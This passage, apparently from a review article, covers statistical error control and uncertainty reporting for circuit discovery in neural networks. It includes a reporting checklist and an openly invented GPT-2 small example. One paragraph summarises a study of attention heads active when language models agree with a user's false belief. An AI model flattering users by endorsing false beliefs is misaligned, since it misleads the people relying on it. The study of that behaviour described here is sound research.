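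To find the smallest circuit, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under a monotonic criterion, every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest set of components that meets this requirement is a lower limit on circuit size, so a valid circuit of that size is provably as small as possible. Some of the circuits they found reached this limit, but other valid circuits of the same size may exist.

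The researchers have so far obtained these guarantees only for small vision networks, with circuits of about 5 to 66 components, and they acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Another problem for language models is that almost all points in a continuous region around a prompt's embeddings would correspond to no text.

### Error rates for features and neurons

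Other researchers have applied multiple-testing methods directly to a network's internal parts. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which features from a sparse autoencoder predict whether a film review is positive. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

The method gives every feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff. The copies should have the same correlations as the originals, but the analyst creates them without using the reviews' labels. A regression then receives both sets, and each feature's score W is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's. For a feature that adds no information about the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features below −t estimates the number of false discoveries above t. The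 cut-off is the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This procedure holds the false discovery rate (FDR) at 10% if the copies are valid. Using 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M and kept 129 of those 512 (25%).

Valid copies must be statistically interchangeable with the originals, and these probably are not. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which practically never produces an exact zero, but sparse features are often exactly zero. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences. The 10% figure is therefore an approximation of unknown accuracy.

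The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so the result also does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features are irrelevant. The fivefold difference in average score between kept and rejected features is weak support, because choosing features by their scores automatically creates such a difference. Enkhbayar measured association with the label and did not patch anything, so the model may not use the selected features.

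*The Tangled Web They Weave* intervenes in networks with seven or eight hidden neurons. The method gradually changes the input until a chosen group of neurons switches off, then tests whether another neuron's activation has changed by more than 1% of its standard deviation. It applies a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level, separately for each group size, so it does not control the error rate across all sizes, input sets and networks.

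For each hand-built network and input set in the experiments, the tests found the same links at every margin tested from 0.1% to 20% of a standard deviation. The number of links ranged from 6 to 16 across these cases. With a margin of zero, the tests found 28 to 90 links, and in two cases the number was still growing at the largest sample size.

The paper also calculates how many inputs its signed-rank test needs. With n inputs, the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 2⁻ⁿ. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level would therefore require at least 22 inputs, even if an edge's effect had the same sign on all of them. Because the test concerns a kind of median, it would miss an edge that matters on fewer than about 29% of inputs, however many were used.

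A significant link is not the same as a circuit edge. The method changes the input, so it also finds links from later neurons to earlier ones, where the network has no connection. Untrained networks had link structures of comparable size, so passing the test does not show that the network learned the link.

These tests fix the number of inputs in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* instead gives anytime-valid uncertainty estimates, which remain valid even if the analyst keeps checking the results while adding data. It is meant for searches that scan many candidates and refine hypotheses along the way.

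### Errors that remain

| Method | What it limits | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability selection, π above one half | Expected number of spurious edges, if null edges are exchangeable | Missing edges, non-uniqueness |
| CIRCUS | No error rate | Spurious edges, missing edges, non-uniqueness |
| Certified Circuits | Changes in the majority vote when prompts change | Consistently kept spurious edges, missing edges, non-uniqueness |
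| Verified circuits | Mismatch with the network over a region; superfluous components, if the criterion is monotonic | Missing backup routes, non-uniqueness |
| Knockoffs | FDR for association with a label, if the copies are valid | Missing features, features the model does not use, non-uniqueness |
| Tests of links between neurons | Family-wise error rate within each group size | Missing links, non-uniqueness |

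When more than one circuit would work, methods that require high agreement between runs can remove all of the interchangeable edges. If either of two edges is enough, and the search keeps one in half of its runs and the other in the rest, a 90% cut-off removes both and the circuit stops working. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest detecting this by counting how often a search selects at least one member of a set. The pair would score 100%, although each edge alone scores 50%, but the analyst still has to know which edges to group.

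## Reporting a circuit with its uncertainty

None of these methods limits both spurious and missing edges, so readers need enough detail about a study to judge each kind of error themselves. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on a standard for what to disclose.

### A checklist

The checklist below applies general statistics to circuits. The examples come from an invented study of Greater-Than in GPT-2 small.

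| What to report | Reason | Invented study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target effect: prompts, corrupted values, output measure, state of the other edges | Changing any of these changes the quantity measured | Fall in the probability difference when one edge carries its value from the 01 prompt and all others stay clean |
| Number of edges tested, and the order | More tests produce more false positives, and a sequential search can depend on the order | EAP scores all 32,491 edges together, and the top 100 go on to patching |
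| Search prompts and test prompts | Effects look too large on the prompts that selected them | 400 pairs for the search, 400 for the test, 400 for scoring the circuit |
| Correction, and the tests it covers | An error rate applies only to the tests in the correction | Bonferroni over the 100 patched edges |
| Smallest detectable effect | A weak test finds little even when much is there | About 0.016 for a typical edge, with 80% power and a margin of 0.005 |
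| Inclusion frequencies | They identify the edges that depend on the sample | Share of 100 bootstrap searches that rank the edge in the top 100 |
| Other circuits that pass the same criteria | Finding one does not rule out others | Edge Pruning finds another that also keeps 90% of the full model's score |
| Every setting tried | Picking the best of several results adds uncounted tests | Two output measures and two kinds of corrupted value, with all four results |

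The study patches only 100 edges on new prompts, so the report should label the other 32,391 as untested. The analyst could patch a random sample of these to estimate how many are real. If 300 randomly chosen edges all had effects below the margin, the 95% upper limit on the number of real edges would still be about 320, or 1% of the untested edges. Ruling out a large number of missing edges therefore takes far more patching than confirming the edges in a small circuit.

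### Kept, undecided and removed

For each patched edge, the invented study gives the mean effect plus or minus 3.48 standard errors. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the probability that all 100 of these intervals contain their true effects is at least 95%. The analyst keeps an edge if its whole interval lies outside the range from −0.005 to 0.005, and removes it if the whole interval lies inside. Any other edge is undecided.

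The p-value tests the hypothesis that the effect is within the margin. The analyst multiplies it by 200, because each of the 100 intervals has two ends, and caps the result at 1. Six of the edges, all with invented figures, are:

| Edge | Mean effect | Interval | Adjusted p-value | Inclusion frequency | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP 10 → output | 0.060 | 0.053 to 0.067 | < 0.001 | 100% | Kept |
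| Head A → output | −0.018 | −0.027 to −0.009 | < 0.001 | 97% | Kept |
| Head B → MLP 9 | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | 1 | 71% | Undecided |
| Head C → MLP 8 | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.011 | 1 | 58% | Undecided |
| Head D → MLP 8 | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 1 | 52% | Removed |
| Head E → MLP 11 | 0.002 | 0.000 to 0.004 | 1 | 96% | Removed |

Head A's edge pushes the model away from the right answer, so patching it raises the score. The edge still belongs in an account of how the model behaves.

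Four edges have an adjusted p-value of 1, but the evidence against them differs greatly. Deleting every non-significant edge would ignore this difference. The edges from heads C and D have the same mean effect, but C's varies five times as much across prompts. The data rule out an effect above the margin for D, while C's effect could be more than twice the margin. The estimated effect of head B's edge is already more than twice the margin. If that estimate is right, the study would need about 1,370 test prompts to have an 80% chance of keeping the edge. It would need about 4,200 to have the same chance of removing C's edge, if that edge's true effect is 0.001.

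Head E's edge appears in 96% of the bootstrap searches, but patching shows that its effect is below the margin. EAP overestimates the effect on nearly every sample, so inclusion frequencies cannot reveal the error.

The analyst should also score the circuit with and without the undecided edges. Suppose 31 edges are kept, 44 are undecided and 25 are removed. The kept edges alone have a probability difference of 0.55, adding the undecided ones raises it to 0.76, and the full model scores 0.82. Some of the undecided edges must matter, although the study does not identify which ones. Each removed edge has little effect when patched while all the others stay clean, but some removed edges may be able to replace each other, so the analyst also needs to patch them all together.

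*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a machine-learning study outside circuit research with 94 reported measurements, treats weak evidence similarly. It reports null results as bounds, with the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and considers any result near a threshold unresolved.

### Published recommendations and the 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets, then reporting both the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, ideally test others, and disclose when a mechanism appears under only one combination of settings. Finally, they recommend varying the intervention, for example by changing the strength of the noise that corrupts the prompts.

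They tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Reports of circuits below that should include a caveat about the circuit's structure. In their own bootstrap experiment, only GPT-2 small's one-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement meets this minimum.

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share about eight of every nine edges. This overlap is easier to reach by chance when the circuits include more of the network. Two random selections of 90% of a network's edges would have an index of about 0.82.

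An average Jaccard index can also hide two distinct circuits. Suppose half the bootstrap searches return one circuit of 40 edges, the other half return another, and the two share 32 edges. Pairs from the same half have an index of 1 and pairs from different halves have 0.67, so the average is about 0.83. The result passes, although eight edges in each circuit depend on which circuit the search found. Plotting all the pairwise values would reveal the two groups, and the inclusion frequencies would show 16 edges at about 50%.

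Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core can fail because of its weakest edges. The index is a useful warning of unstable results, but researchers should publish the inclusion frequencies and tested effects with it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the test against randomized networks, the full set of circuits that pass, and the error that remains even for the best explanation found. Much of this takes little compute because bootstrapping can reuse stored activations. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

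The reporting checklist in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* includes the prompt distribution, the distribution of interventions, the score and an anytime-valid interval. Researchers who sample interventions adaptively should also explain how they corrected for the adaptive sampling. Those who scan many components should either correct for the number of comparisons or warn readers that selection makes the intervals optimistic.

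That paper's experiment on GPT-2 small also shows why an interval for the whole circuit is not enough. The experiment restored groups of 3 to 13 attention heads in corrupted IOI prompts and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. Every group recovered 96% to 97% of it on average. With the more efficient of two methods, 110 prompts were enough to establish at least 90% recovery for the three-head circuit, and 102 were enough for the 13-head circuit. Both results can be correct, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the other ten heads belong in the circuit.

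### How other fields report uncertain findings

Genomics researchers have long had to report results from thousands of tests. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of a study that tests 20,000 genes and reports 400 at an FDR of 5%. Readers should expect about 20 of the 400 to be false positives. The 5% applies to the list as a whole, and a gene that barely passes is more likely to be a false positive than one far beyond the cut-off. The book recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for screening and Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni, for confirming particular claims.

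*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the same division in particle physics. A broad scan can allow a controlled share of false leads, but a claim of discovery must meet the stricter family-wise standard. The invented circuit study does the same, except that its EAP shortlist has no error rate.

Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines for interpretability, similar to the MIAME standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. MIAME lists the minimum information researchers must report about such an experiment. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of a good study. Their examples of what to check include tests on random networks and results under several choices of corrupted prompt.

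Causal discovery is a less useful model. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), users of the PC algorithm generally treat the significance level as a tuning parameter that balances false edges against missing ones. The level, like τ in ACDC, then has no simple connection to the error rate of the finished graph. When researchers want explicit error control, the survey recommends the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

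The neuroscience paper *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* comes closer to what circuit reports need. It corrects for multiple testing across its whole search at a false discovery rate of 10%, chosen because the analysis is exploratory. It also plots the number of connections found at 1%, 5% and 20%, so readers can see how much the result depends on the chosen level. A second plot compares the strength of the connections that pass at each level with an independent measure of the brain's wiring. Researchers usually have no comparable measure for a language model.

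### Reporting practice in 2026

Barez and colleagues list stability as one of five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods, but they note that the field still lacks standard protocols and that researchers often report carefully selected examples.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence each method can provide. Readers could take about 54% of the claims as stronger than the evidence. The average share of such claims was highest, at 64%, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery. A common example is calling a result "the circuit" after showing only that some circuit works.

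These figures are rough because language models did most of the coding, with only moderate agreement between them. "The circuit" may also simply mean the one the researchers found. Excluding claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase like this lowers the overall share to 47%. The study also doesn't measure how many papers control error rates. Still, it is easy to write "a circuit" when nobody has ruled out alternatives.

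Some 2026 papers correct for multiple tests, but the correction may not cover the search. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads that are active both when a model agrees with a user's false belief and when it judges a false statement. Pandey intervened on these heads in six models with three methods and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 18 results. Fourteen passed at the 5% level, and an appendix describes the other four.

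None of these 18 tests concerns an individual edge. The paper also traces 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B and reports a correlation of 0.993 between their effects in the two situations. A few strong edges can produce such a correlation even if many of the weak ones are spurious. The correction also doesn't cover the ranking of heads that determined where to intervene. Pandey supports this ranking with permutation tests. These show that the overlap between the two situations exceeds chance, but they don't give an error rate for each head.

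The four failures belong in an undecided class. Two come from Qwen3-8B, which already agreed with the user on every test prompt, and Pandey rightly attributes them to that ceiling. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with average values raised the rate of agreement by 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to 17. Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to redundancy in large models. That may be correct, but the interval includes the 10.5-point increase that another intervention produced in the same model, so the data do not show that the effect is small.

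*The Tangled Web They Weave* corrects over the search within each group size and finds the same links with the Benjamini–Hochberg, Benjamini–Yekutieli and Bonferroni procedures, but its networks are tiny. Wang corrects over the whole search when mapping GPT-2 small, but does not measure effects on a behaviour.

Other papers do well on different checklist items. *Explanation Multiplicity* accounts for every setting in its grid, including those that failed. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code-writing models, separates exploration from testing. An effect found during exploration can be tested for confirmation only once, on new data and with a fixed hypothesis. Holm's correction covers only these confirmatory tests.
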